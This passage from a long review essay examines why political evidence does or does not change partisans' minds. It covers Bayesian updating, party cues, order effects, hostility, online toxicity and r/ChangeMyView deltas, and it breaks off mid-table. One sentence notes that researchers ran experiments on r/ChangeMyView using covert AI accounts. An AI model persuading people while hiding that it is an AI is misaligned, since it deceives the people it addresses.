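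Bayes' rule predicts nearly the same result. A study with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 moves one reader from 30% to 35% and another from 70% to just over 74%. Eight independent studies of that strength would bring the first reader to 72% and the second to 93%. They would still be 21 points apart, even though neither had shown any bias. So lasting disagreement doesn't prove that evidence has failed to move people, since they may just have started far apart and not seen much evidence since.

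A larger set of experiments suggests that parallel movement is common. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, tested messages about Covid-19 on 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. Where facts about vaccines and boosters made people more willing to have them, the increase was similar for strong Democrats, strong Republicans and everyone in between. Baxter-King and colleagues also use "parallel" to describe messages that moved nobody, which is a little generous. The two sides of an issue can also move by different amounts. In the minimum wage experiment, the videos against an increase lowered supporters' preferred wage by $1.70 and opponents' by $0.70.

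The effects of evidence also wear off. Nyhan gives the example of Barack Obama's birth certificate, which the president released in April 2011 to answer the false claim that he was born abroad. The number of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. People keep hearing false claims from politicians they like, and they often don't see the corrections. Of the Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check.

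### A party leader's position against an argument

A party cue is information about which party or leader supports a position. Cues can divide people, which facts usually do not. When Baxter-King and colleagues told people in October 2020 that Donald Trump endorsed a Covid-19 vaccine, Republicans became more willing to have it and Democrats less. The following April, endorsements from Obama and Joe Biden made unvaccinated people in both parties less willing to be vaccinated. That surprised the researchers, although Democrats who were still unvaccinated by then may not have been very attached to their party.

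In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested whether loyalty to a leader stops people from listening to the other side. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for their own party's candidate, Trump or Biden, in 2020. Each participant rated 5 of 24 policy issues on a seven-point scale. Before giving each opinion, they saw their leader's position, one of 48 messages arguing against that position, both, or neither. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) gives the example of waterboarding, which Trump had defended. Some Republicans read a message saying that it rarely produced reliable intelligence and that America was "better than that".

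The ratings from the group that saw both Trump's position and the argument can show whether his position makes people ignore the argument. In a hypothetical example, Republicans who see nothing rate waterboarding at 5.0, those who learn only Trump's position rate it at 5.4, and those who read only the argument rate it at 4.7. If people treat the two as separate pieces of evidence, those who see both should rate it at 5.1, because the argument still lowers their rating by 0.3. If Trump's position makes them ignore the argument, they should rate it at 5.4.

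These numbers are invented, but the real results followed the first pattern. Knowing the leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but the message moved them about as much whether or not they knew their leader disagreed. This held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reanalysed the data and got the same results.

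In a commentary for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Rand and Tappin argue that party cues should not discourage anyone from trying to persuade the other side. The experiment supports that, but it gives weaker support to another conclusion, in the MIT Sloan announcement, that cues work because they carry useful information and not because of blind loyalty. A voter could back waterboarding purely out of loyalty to Trump and still be moved a little by an argument against it. Arguments also faced less opposition in the survey than they usually do in politics, because participants saw only the leader's position, without the reasons and talking points that partisan media would normally supply.

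Later work gives the information theory some support. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) tested the idea that people use party cues as a shortcut. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), participants relied less on the cue when they had clear information about the policy, but encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. This fits the view that people follow their leader partly because they don't know what a policy would do.

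### Agreeing on the facts and disputing the blame

People can accept an unwelcome fact and still avoid what it implies about their party. Bisgaard (2019), in *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning*, showed participants in the United States and Denmark either good or bad news about economic growth. In four experiments, supporters and opponents of the government changed their view of the economy in the same way. But they credited their own party for success and blamed others for failure.

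Bisgaard also gave people credible arguments about whether the government was responsible for the economy, but these did little to reduce the partisan difference. Participants found the same argument strong or weak depending on whether the economic news was good or bad. When Bisgaard let people explain the economy in their own words, without asking about the government, they still gave explanations that were convenient for their party.

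An unbiased person could do much the same, even though this looks like motivated reasoning. Suppose a supporter of the president thinks that growth will be good 80% of the time if the president's policies drive the economy, and 50% of the time if outside forces do. Good news then has a likelihood ratio of 80/50, or 1.6, in favour of the president being responsible, and bad news has a ratio of 20/50, or 0.4. Starting from even odds, the supporter ends up 62% sure that the president is responsible after good news and 29% sure after bad news. A critic who expects the president's policies to produce good growth only 20% of the time ends up 29% sure after good news and 62% sure after bad news. The two differ only because they began with different opinions of the president's competence, and one growth figure is not enough to settle which of them is right.

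Whatever the cause, voters who agree that the economy has shrunk may still not think the government should lose votes for it.

### Survey answers as cheering

In a March 2018 poll that Nyhan cites, 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans endorsed the unsupported claim that Russia had tampered with vote tallies in the 2016 election. Some of those Democrats may have believed it, but others may have endorsed it to express their opinion of Trump. Researchers call answering for that reason expressive responding, or partisan cheerleading.

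Paying people for accuracy can discourage cheering. In two experiments reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know". Without a payment for "don't know", someone with no idea loses nothing by guessing in their party's favour. If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 40 cents, for instance, someone who wants the money should answer only when at least 40% sure. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gulf in beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

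Nyhan is not convinced that people who give false answers in surveys are hiding what they know. If they were, payment should make their answers more accurate, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Payment may instead make people think harder or guess differently, which nobody pays them to do outside surveys. On the most prominent disputes, incentives reduce false answers only modestly. People also seem to act on their partisan beliefs when they stand to lose by it, for example in financial decisions.

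The two sides' beliefs are closer than their survey answers suggest. Bullock and colleagues also found that people often recognize how little they know about politics. A Republican who gives the party's answer when unpaid, but says "don't know" when offered 40 cents for that response, had a weak hunch that suited their party rather than secretly agreeing with the Democrats. A weak hunch should be easier to change than a conviction, so large partisan gaps in unpaid surveys can exaggerate how hard people are to persuade. Cheering could also hide persuasion, since a person who privately accepts a correction may keep giving the party's answer.

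### From facts to policies and feelings

Evidence often changes a factual belief more than the policy view that seems to depend on it. In the death penalty experiment, going from two hostile reports to two favourable ones moved opponents about 1.0 point on the seven-point scale in their belief that executions reduce crime, but only 0.2 in their support for the death penalty. Supporters moved about 1.0 and 0.7. An opponent may think the state has no right to kill anyone, or may worry about executing innocent people. Evidence about deterrence answers neither objection, so an opponent can accept it fully and still oppose the death penalty.

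Values may also help explain results from Poland that seem less encouraging. *Facts Won't Save Us* (Kossowska and Knorr, 2026) summarizes experiments in which people read strong arguments against their own views. Participants changed their minds less about political topics, such as abortion and immigration, than about non-political ones. Those on the far left and far right changed less than those near the centre. Kossowska and Knorr think this is because political beliefs are part of people's identity. In a brain-imaging study of people with strong left-wing views, those who most resisted counterarguments had more activity in a region associated with thinking about oneself.

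Identity may well play a part, but even without it, people at the extremes would move less than people in the centre, because the same evidence moves a firm belief by fewer points than an uncertain one. The brain scans don't establish that identity is the cause, because people who hold a belief firmly for good reasons may also think about themselves when somebody attacks it.

Feelings about the parties may be even harder to change. PsyPost's *Elite rhetoric about Trump’s prosecution had limited impact* describes an experiment with messages about the criminal case against Trump. The prosecutor's message made people who leaned Republican, but not strong Republicans, slightly more opposed to retaliation such as firing the prosecutor. Neither that message nor the competing rhetoric measurably changed affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the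 other.

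## How taking a side and meeting hostility change the reading of evidence

Most participants in the experiments on opposing evidence read it quietly, with nothing to defend and nobody insulting them. People in an online argument have usually taken a side before they see the other side's evidence, and that evidence often comes with abuse. Either could make them read the evidence less fairly, even if they would otherwise have given it full weight.

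### Why the order of information can reveal a motive

Little and Nunnari tested the effect of taking a side by using the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order of new information doesn't affect the final odds. Each piece of information multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

Suppose a voter initially gives even odds that a ballot measure is a good idea. Support from the voter's own party has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a critical article has a ratio of ½. If the voter learns of the party's support first, belief in the measure rises to 75% and then falls to 60%. If the voter reads the article first, belief falls to 33% and then rises to 60%.

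Now suppose the voter wants the party to be right, and so ignores criticism of anything it supports. If this voter hears about the party first, they skip the article and stay at 75%. If the article comes first, they have no reason to skip it and still end at 60%. The 15-point difference is an order effect that an unbiased reader would not show.

In most experiments, distrust of a source is hard to tell from motivated reasoning, but distrust can't make a Bayesian's final belief depend on the order in which they learn things. Imagine an article in favour of the measure whose author is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or someone who is guessing. A reader who already knows that the author is the expert goes from 50% to 100% confidence in the measure. A reader who finds out afterwards goes from 50% to 75% on reading the article, and then to 100%. Both end at 100%, even though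 the article itself moved them by different amounts.

The test can miss some kinds of bias. A voter might read the article, learn that their party supports the measure, and only then decide the article was rubbish. That voter would show no order effect. Little and Nunnari assume this is uncommon because it takes effort to go back over old information. The test also misses any motive that shaped people's beliefs before the experiment began, and Thaler points out that strong prior beliefs may come from motivated reasoning.

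### Party endorsements of real ballot measures

For their first study, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans through the survey platform Prolific. They chose six recent state ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully present either party as the one in favour. One was Colorado's Proposition 131 of 2024, which would have let voters rank candidates by preference. Some participants learned that two Democrats, Senator John Hickenlooper and Governor Jared Polis, supported it and that two Republicans opposed it.

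Participants said how likely they would be to vote for each proposition. They then saw the endorsements and a short reason for or against it, in random order, and answered again. Support was about 12 percentage points higher when the endorsements came from their own party rather than the other party. Seeing a favourable reason rather than an unfavourable one raised support by 5.5 points, less than half as much. Participants also rated reasons about 10 points higher out of 100 when they already agreed with them. But people who trust their own and their party's judgement would give the same answers without any motivated reasoning.

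The order made no detectable difference. In the analysis that Little and Nunnari had planned in advance, an endorsement had 0.8 points less effect when it came first, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error ruled out an effect much above 1 point in the expected direction. The result was similar when participants estimated how many members of their own party would support the proposition, with a financial incentive to be accurate. Knowing the party's position in advance also didn't help them remember phrases that agreed with it.

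This null result is less conclusive than its narrow margin suggests, because the reasons had so little effect. The effects of favourable and unfavourable reasons differed by only about 5 points, so even if everyone who knew their party's position had completely ignored any reason against it, the order effect would have been roughly 2.5 points. An upper limit of about 1 point therefore still allows for people having discounted unwelcome reasons by up to 40%. Participants also read only one short reason per proposition, which they could easily have reconsidered when the endorsement came afterwards.

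The propositions were also fairly neutral. Little and Nunnari needed this because people already know where the parties stand on an issue like abortion, so the study couldn't have revealed the parties' positions late. But it means the study tested party loyalty on propositions that gave people little reason to be loyal.

### Arguing for an assigned side

The second study left parties out. Another 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against each of three propositions. Little and Nunnari chose the side at random and offered a bonus to participants whose argument was more persuasive than someone else's. Participants read four short pieces of information about each proposition. In some cases they learned their side before reading, and in others afterwards.

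People arguing for a proposition ended up more likely to vote for it than people arguing against it. The gap was 7.1 points among those who learned their side after reading and 11.8 points among those who learned it first. The 7.1-point gap may have arisen because writing the argument persuaded participants, or because they wanted to seem consistent. It isn't evidence of biased reading, since these participants had read everything before they had a side. The additional 4.7 points in the other group are evidence of bias, because only the order can explain them. When participants estimated other people's support instead of their own, the order effect was about half as large but still distinguishable from zero.

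People's support was about 10 points higher after entirely positive information than after entirely negative information, and learning their side in advance did not significantly weaken this effect.

It is less clear why the order mattered. Little and Nunnari had predicted that people who knew their side would be better at remembering information that helped it. The difference was in the right direction, at 1.7 points, but could easily have been chance. They then ran two analyses that they had not specified in advance:

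- They tracked support while people were reading. Between the first and fourth pieces of information, people who knew they would argue in favour became about 2 points more supportive relative to people who knew they would argue against. This would explain about half of the order effect.
- They used ChatGPT to check which pieces of information people had used in their arguments. People mostly used the ones that helped their case, and this preference was slightly stronger, by about 2 points, if they had known their side while reading.

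The rest of the order effect may have nothing to do with reading. People who learned their side early moved towards it twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote the argument. Those who learned it late had both experiences at once and moved towards it only once. The order effect is well supported, but the claim that biased reading causes it depends on tests that the researchers chose after seeing the data.

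Ordinary features of memory might also contribute. Little and Nunnari cite a 1972 experiment in which people remembered vague sentences about doing laundry better if they knew the topic beforehand. Knowing which side one will argue could similarly help people organize the information. People also tend to remember the first and last items in a series better than those in the middle. Little and Nunnari reply that a similar change of order had no effect in their first study. This is some evidence against an order effect, but participants in that study received only one reason, while those in the second received four pieces of information and so had more to remember selectively.

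Most earlier experiments on bargaining and on giving advice found the same pattern, and the effect was stronger when people learned their role or incentive first. Little and Nunnari mention one exception, in which people made a consumer choice instead of arguing.

### Experienced debaters persuade themselves too

People who write a few paragraphs for a small bonus may be easier to sway than people who argue often and well. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organizers assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement.

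Just before they spoke, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that would help their side. They also thought their side had the stronger case, expecting it to win more of the debates in other rooms. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, larger than the differences associated with the debaters' own politics. A tenfold increase in the payment for accurate answers did not clearly reduce them, which suggests that the debaters believed their answers.

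An hour of debate left the effects at about the same size, even though debaters could afterwards count more arguments for the other side. Disagreements that came from their own politics did narrow, so hearing the other side's arguments seems to have brought people closer together, except on the question they were being scored on. The effects were only about a fifth of the average size found in laboratory studies of the same phenomenon. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies may have picked unusually divisive topics, or that journals may have favoured striking results.

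### Why arguing might have this effect

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning evolved to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments other people make. This would explain biases that look like faults if reasoning exists to help individuals find the truth. If they are right, people will reason one-sidedly when they build a case, because the other side's best points are of little use in persuading anyone. They will be fairer when they judge someone else's case, because they depend on what others tell them but are also vulnerable to misinformation.

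This argumentative theory fits the contrast between Little and Nunnari's two studies quite well. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes its study of debaters as a test of the theory. It also reports that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher, so convincing oneself may help to convince others.

None of these experiments can establish what reasoning evolved for. One simpler explanation is that people who have to make a case spend most of their time on one side's arguments, then fail to allow for this when they form an opinion. Schwardmann and colleagues found that such lopsided preparation accounted for part of their effect. Little and Nunnari also cite an experiment by Zhang and Rand, in which rewarding people for paying attention to particular information had much the same effect as giving them a position to argue. If attention explains the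 whole effect, people can become biased without wanting their side to be right, and making them prepare both sides should remove most of the bias.

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument but thinks it later came to support reflection and decisions too. On that view, people can reason about a ballot measure without preparing to defend a position on it.

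### Hostility towards the other party

Little and Nunnari's participants had no opponent to dislike. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) reports two experiments on the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare. Both used articles claiming that the law was either slowing or speeding up the growth of health costs. Democrats and Republicans consider health costs about equally important, so differences in values could not easily explain different reactions to the articles.

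The first experiment took place in 2016, with 1,514 workers on Mechanical Turk. Some read articles with strong evidence, some read articles with weak evidence, and a control group read something unrelated. Both parties moved towards the evidence. Kim estimated the effect of unwelcome articles for each party and each strength of evidence, on both views of the law and beliefs about its costs, and all eight estimates were statistically significant. On average the articles reduced the gap between the parties' support for the law by 4 percentage points. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence, but it did not make them more partisan. When Kim surveyed participants again about 80 and 160 days later, most of the effects had faded, and the effects of welcome information had lasted no longer than those of unwelcome information.

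For the second experiment, in August 2018, Kim recruited 4,506 people and tried to make some of them feel hostile before they read anything. Some wrote about why they preferred their own party and disliked the other, while the rest wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party. The first task left people's affective polarization 6 to 7 degrees higher than the second, on feeling thermometers from 0 to 100, which is about half of the increase in the United States over three decades.

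Kim also varied the tone of the articles. The uncivil versions contained the same evidence as the civil ones but added insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". The calm condition combined the task of criticizing one's own party with a civil article, and Kim counted the other three combinations as hostile. The effects on support for the law, in percentage points, were:

| | Calm condition | Hostile conditions |
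|---|---|---|
| Shift towards an article that suited the reader's party | 4 | 7 |
| Shift towards an article that did not | 6 | 3 |
| Change in the gap between the parties | −2 | +5 |

Hostility halved the effect of unwelcome evidence but did not, on average, make it backfire. The parties moved apart because welcome evidence also became more persuasive. The largest difference was among Republicans who read a civil article in favour of the law. Those who had just criticized their own party became 6 points more supportive, while those who had just criticized the Democrats did not change their position. Kim also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would respond to unwelcome evidence. The simulated responses closely matched those of real participants in the calm condition but not in the hostile ones.

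The insults are weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than the writing task, because a reader might reasonably trust an article less when its author calls people idiots. The writing task did not change the articles, and by itself it did not change anyone's view of the law. It could still have reminded people of legitimate reasons to distrust the other party, which they had forgotten but a perfect Bayesian would already have taken into account.

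Everyone with a party did one of the two writing tasks, so some of the contrast might come from people becoming unusually open-minded after criticizing their own party, rather than from hostility. The first experiment makes this less likely, because its participants did no such writing and the parties still moved closer together.

### Insults aimed at people's strongest views

Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, partly check Kim's result on a wider range of topics. They asked people to name an issue they cared deeply about, then had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against each person's position. Participants learned only afterwards that the arguments came from an AI. In the first two experiments, brief, neutral counterarguments either had no effect or made people slightly less certain, even when the researchers told them not to worry about accuracy and to consider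 what each statement meant to them given their existing beliefs.

Velez and Liu's third experiment used a longer rebuttal that disagreed strongly but stayed civil. It lowered people's agreement with their own position by about half a point on a seven-point scale. For the fourth, Velez and Liu asked the model for emotionally charged attacks. A supporter of free public universities, for example, read that it was "time to stop expecting handouts". People who read these attacks became more willing to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it. The researchers had created these two measures because most people had already chosen the highest answer on the usual scales.

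The fifth experiment compared both tones in 1,922 people, and only one of the two earlier signs of hardening reappeared. The hostile argument clearly increased people's willingness to bear costs, by 0.20 points, while the civil argument's effect was uncertain, at 0.09 points. The hostile argument had almost no effect on people's willingness to defend their position, and the civil argument reduced it.

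These measures also record how strongly people would defend a view, which is different from how likely they think it is to be right. Someone who has just read an insult may be keener to defend free tuition without being any surer that it would work. Together with Kim's results, the experiments are good evidence that abuse weakens persuasion, but the evidence that it pushes beliefs in the opposite direction is much weaker.

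### Bias without an argument

Findings are mixed on whether people who only evaluate claims, without arguing or meeting hostility, read them unfairly. Little and Nunnari's first study found no such bias, but the members of Team Spain and Team Greece in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* accepted convenient claims more readily even with nothing to argue about. *Group membership biases children's evaluation of evidence* (Confer, Champ and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias in children aged four to six. Children who had joined a group were more convinced by evidence for the group's belief and less convinced by evidence against it. Little and Nunnari looked for a similar effect of party endorsement, which is much like a group's belief, and did not find it.

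Part of the conflict may come from what people were judging. A claim that Spain has more Nobel Prize winners than Greece makes Team Spain look good. The merits of ranked voting reflect on a party only if the party has a firm position, and the endorsements only weakly suggested that it did. Participants guessed that about 70% of the proposition's supporters were Democrats after seeing two Democratic supporters, and about 40% after seeing two Republican ones. Thaler, whose participants also had nobody to argue with, did find bias, but on questions that divide the parties much more clearly.

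The studies also measured different things. The team experiment recorded which statements people accepted, including statements they could only guess about. Someone who always gives their own side the benefit of the doubt would look biased in that experiment, but would not show an order effect if they were just as generous when the endorsement came second.

Given these differences, it seems most likely that arguing strengthens a bias that group loyalty can also produce on its own. Little and Nunnari suggest that situations matter more than people's partisanship or other personal traits. That may be true of obscure ballot measures, but their studies cannot show that it holds for issues the parties have fought over for years.

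### From assigned sides to online arguments

People who argue online choose their side, usually because they already believe in it. Little and Nunnari suspect that letting participants choose would have brought out the partisan bias that was missing from their first study. But a chosen side may instead have less effect than an assigned one, because people who hold a view firmly have less room to move towards it and have already heard many of the arguments. Random assignment makes the experiments convincing, but it also means that participants' sides don't reflect the loyalty that brings most people into political arguments.

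The experiments do resemble online argument in one respect. A person who opens a link from an opponent almost always knows their own side already, like the participants whose views ended up 11.8 points apart. Someone who looks at the evidence before any argument starts, whether in a newspaper or through a chatbot, is more like the participants who learned their side later.

People arguing online also tend to take a side and meet hostility at the same time. Little and Nunnari's participants wrote arguments but met no abuse, and Kim's read abuse but did not have to reply. The two effects could add up, or one could make the other redundant, since someone already angry at the other party may read evidence like an advocate without being assigned a side. The debating competitions come closest to a real exchange because opponents answered each other, but they had strict rules and impartial judges,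 and debaters changed sides between rounds.

Arguing for an assigned side can move people away from their own views as well as towards them. Little and Nunnari therefore suggest that people could reduce polarization by arguing against what they believe, not just by listening to the other side. They also speculate that politicians, activists and others who spend much of their time arguing may read political evidence less fairly than ordinary voters.

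## Who argues about politics online, and what changes minds there

People who argue a lot may also write much of what everyone else reads, so if they do read evidence less fairly than others, the effect reaches beyond them. Most social media users read political posts without replying, and a small minority writes most of the posts. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) observed this division form in new communities, whose members had no reputations or old quarrels.

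### Who posts and who stays silent

The researchers recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums called subreddits, and randomly assigned them to six private subreddits. Over four weeks in the summer of 2024, the researchers opened discussions of 20 political issues there and surveyed participants every week. The surveys let them ask people who never posted what they thought of the discussions, which is impossible with a collection of posts alone.

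331 participants wrote 5,819 comments, and the most active wrote 114. The other participants wrote nothing, and Oswald and colleagues counted those who also ignored the weekly surveys as dropouts rather than silent readers.

Silent readers were more likely than posters to find their group toxic, polarized, disrespectful and ill-informed. Age, gender and education did not predict who stayed silent. But among people who posted, those who found the group toxic, polarized and ill-informed posted more, as did men, people with a strong interest in politics, and people who thought their own views were far from the group's.

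Oswald and colleagues explain this as selection in two stages. Unpleasant discussions put most people off writing a first comment, and those who do post mind unpleasantness less and may even find it motivating. This is plausible, but in the second stage, commenting more could also lead people to see more toxicity. Someone who writes 100 comments will probably get more rude replies than someone who writes two, and the surveys asked about toxicity while the discussions were going on, so the answers could reflect those replies.

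The discussions were mild by Reddit's standards. An automated classifier gave the comments an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for comments the same people wrote elsewhere on the site. People's impressions of how toxic their group was correlated only weakly (0.15) with the classifier's scores, so people in the same forum can disagree about how toxic it is. Those who found their group more toxic were less likely to speak, even after the researchers controlled for the classifier's scores.

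The researchers also tried to even out participation. In two of the communities they paid people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, which helped somewhat. In two others they reminded people to stay civil, which had no detectable effect, though there was little incivility to reduce.

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (2024) seems to contradict this experiment. It concludes from discussions on several platforms that toxicity neither deters people from taking part nor draws them in. Both results could be right, because if toxicity silences some people while others post more, the number of comments may hardly change.

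### Status-seekers and habitually toxic people

In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) found that people who were hostile in online political discussions were just as hostile offline. Bor and Petersen describe them as status-driven individuals who are drawn to politics. Their eight studies, with 8,434 participants in total, gave little support to the mismatch hypothesis, a popular explanation that the internet makes ordinary people more hostile because they cannot see the person they are insulting.

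In *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*, a summary for the American Political Science Association, Khan reports that people who were not hostile tended to avoid online political discussions in two of the three samples, even when the discussions were civil. Online debate may also feel worse than face-to-face conversation because an insult on social media can reach thousands of strangers, rather than the handful of people at a dinner table.

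In *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 15,202 people in 30 countries. They asked people how often in the past 30 days they had been hostile online and in person, for example by ridiculing someone for their views. Someone one standard deviation more hostile than average in person was typically 0.77 standard deviations more hostile than average online, and the link was strong in every country.

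The survey also measured status-driven risk-taking, a willingness to accept danger for money, power or prestige. For one item, people said whether they would enjoy being famous and powerful even at a high risk of assassination. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure scored 0.32 higher on online hostility. To the researchers' surprise, affective polarization showed no relationship with hostility. If people were abusive mainly because they disliked the other party, those who disliked it most should have been the most abusive.

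These figures are self-reported. Someone who readily admits to ridiculing people in person may also be more willing to admit to doing it online and to wanting fame, which would make both relationships look stronger than they are. Bor and colleagues reply that earlier studies found self-reported hostility to match actual behaviour on social media fairly well. The survey also can't establish causation, because people may become hostile online first and then become hostile offline.

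Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, analysed what 6.3 million Reddit users wrote instead of relying on self-reports. They wanted to know whether people who are toxic in partisan forums are also toxic in forums about unrelated subjects, such as films or programming. They classified a forum as partisan if its users overwhelmingly came from one political side. They discarded any comment in the nonpartisan forums that contained political words such as "democrat" or "amendment".

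About a million users had commented at least five times in each kind of forum. The correlation between their toxicity in one kind and in the other was 0.47. It was 0.60 among users with at least 20 comments in each, whose toxicity can be measured more reliably.

Mamakos and Finkel then looked only at nonpartisan forums, and compared users who also commented in partisan ones with users who never did. Those active on one political side were more toxic by 0.26 standard deviations, and those active on both sides by 0.54. The average user active on both sides was therefore more toxic than roughly 70% of the users who stayed out of partisan forums. Left-wing and right-wing users were almost equally toxic.

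The result for people active on both sides doesn't fit well with the idea that echo chambers cause the hostility, since these users had left theirs. It also doesn't look much like tribal loyalty, although some of them may have visited the other side's forums to fight for their own side.

Partisan forums probably don't teach people to be rude elsewhere. Mamakos and Finkel followed the same users over time and found that previous partisan activity explained less than 0.1% of the variation in how toxic they were in nonpartisan forums.

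The study doesn't establish users' motives. Someone who insults people in a film forum may want status there, or may just be disagreeable. Other influences could also matter a lot, because a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the differences between users, and one of 0.60 for about 36%.

### Opponents and audiences

If hostility also comes from defending a group, people should be ruder to opponents than to allies. Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter*, looked for this in replies Americans posted in 2020, inferring each user's politics from the accounts they followed. About a third of each side's replies went to the other side, and these were more often toxic than replies to allies. The difference was small among users near the political centre, where 3.1% of replies to opponents were toxic, against 2.7% of replies to allies.

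The subject, rather than the opponent, may explain some of this difference. Topics that drew more replies across party lines also drew more toxic replies (a correlation of 0.76), and people may write more angrily about impeachment than about food, whoever they are talking to.

The toxicity of political talk also varies by forum. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, estimate that nearly half of the political talk on Reddit takes place in forums where politics makes up less than a quarter of the content. In these nonpolitical forums, replies to political opponents were on average less toxic than even replies to allies in political forums, so meeting an opponent is not enough to make people hostile. Different people may use the two kinds of forum, or the same people may behave better when they have come to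 talk about a shared hobby.

Some people also adjust to their audience. In *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company*, Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2025) studied how more than a million Reddit users moralized politics. They trained language models on each side's comments and measured how closely words associated with one party were associated with being moral or immoral. Dolan (2025) reports in *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* that right-wing users moralized politics strongly among allies and noticeably less in mixed company, such as a forum about parenting. Left-wing users moralized it about equally in both settings.

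In the Twitter data, by contrast, Democrats were the ones who changed their tone. They sounded friendly and empathetic with each other but accusatory and dismissive with Republicans. Republicans sounded much the same with everyone, partly because many of their replies to Democrats were about personal matters such as births and marriages. The Twitter study compares the people being answered, while the other study compares the people likely to be reading. Neither shows that one party is more tribal overall.

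Audience effects are as consistent with the status account as with group loyalty. A person who condemns the other party in front of allies may be defending the group or seeking its approval. Approval does seem to encourage people to comment. In the experiment with the six subreddits, participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes went on to comment more. For politicians, rudeness sometimes increases engagement. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *From Attention to Dialogue*, found that incivility in replies across party lines raised engagement with Republican state legislators by 18%. But engagement fell when legislators of either party were uncivil while mentioning an opponent in their own posts.

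These studies suggest that group loyalty explains less of the hostility online than people commonly think. Much of that hostility comes from people who are hostile anyway and who find a subject and an audience in politics. Loyalty still helps determine whom they attack.

### What hostile users are trying to do

*Toxic speech as political participation* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who had been toxic in political discussions on Facebook and Twitter. Many saw their behaviour as a way of taking part in politics. Some were venting frustration, some thought bluntness was the way to get at the truth, and some wanted to persuade or mobilize others.

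People asked to justify their rudeness have an obvious reason to give a more respectable motive than enjoyment, and 25 interviews can't show how common each motive is. But the answers are a reminder that a person can want both to gain status and to win others over. Rudeness may make them less persuasive, though, since hostility halved the effect of unwelcome evidence in Kim's experiment.

Some abuse isn't meant to persuade its target. In *Beyond ad hominem attacks*, Shea, Omapang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 6,500 replies to news videos on YouTube and Twitter to see how people object to comments they think nobody should make. Personal attacks were the most common method. Calling someone a liar can succeed without changing what anyone believes, because it may be meant to stop them talking, and it also warns onlookers that they will get the same treatment if they repeat the comment.

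### How r/ChangeMyView records a changed view

Researchers usually can't see whether an online argument has changed anyone's mind. The subreddit r/ChangeMyView is an exception. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the user's view, the user publicly awards its author a badge called a delta, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for change. Researchers have also run experiments on the subreddit with covert AI accounts.

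A delta can mean less than a complete conversion. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish posters who abandon their view, posters who revise or qualify it, and posters who admit that a reply made a good point but don't really change their minds. Deltas miss people who become a little less sure and don't mention it, and people who are persuaded a week later.

For their study of what earns a delta, Freeborn and colleagues used an existing collection of 3,051 posts with 293,297 comments. To capture how each discussion was already going, they cut it off at a random point and asked the language model Llama 3 to rate how likely the original poster was to change their mind, from 1 to 10. They then converted the ratings into probabilities, with 1 as 0% and 10 as 100%.

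Next, they had a language model describe the persuasive strategies in each reply in a word or two. This produced more than 1,700 phrases, which the model and the researchers grouped into ten categories. The model then went through the replies again and marked which of the ten each one used. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how the odds of a delta vary with several features at once. In the version that predicted best, the coefficients were:

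| Strategy | Examples | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | Granting a point, finding common ground | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | Acknowledging emotions, expressing gratitude | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | Citing evidence, quoting sources | +0.07 |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | Emotional language, personal attacks | +0.02 |
| Setting boundaries and limitations | Establishing exceptions | −0.10 |
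| Reframing and redefining | Redefining terms | −0.11 |
| Providing alternative perspectives | Counterexamples, other explanations | −0.14 |
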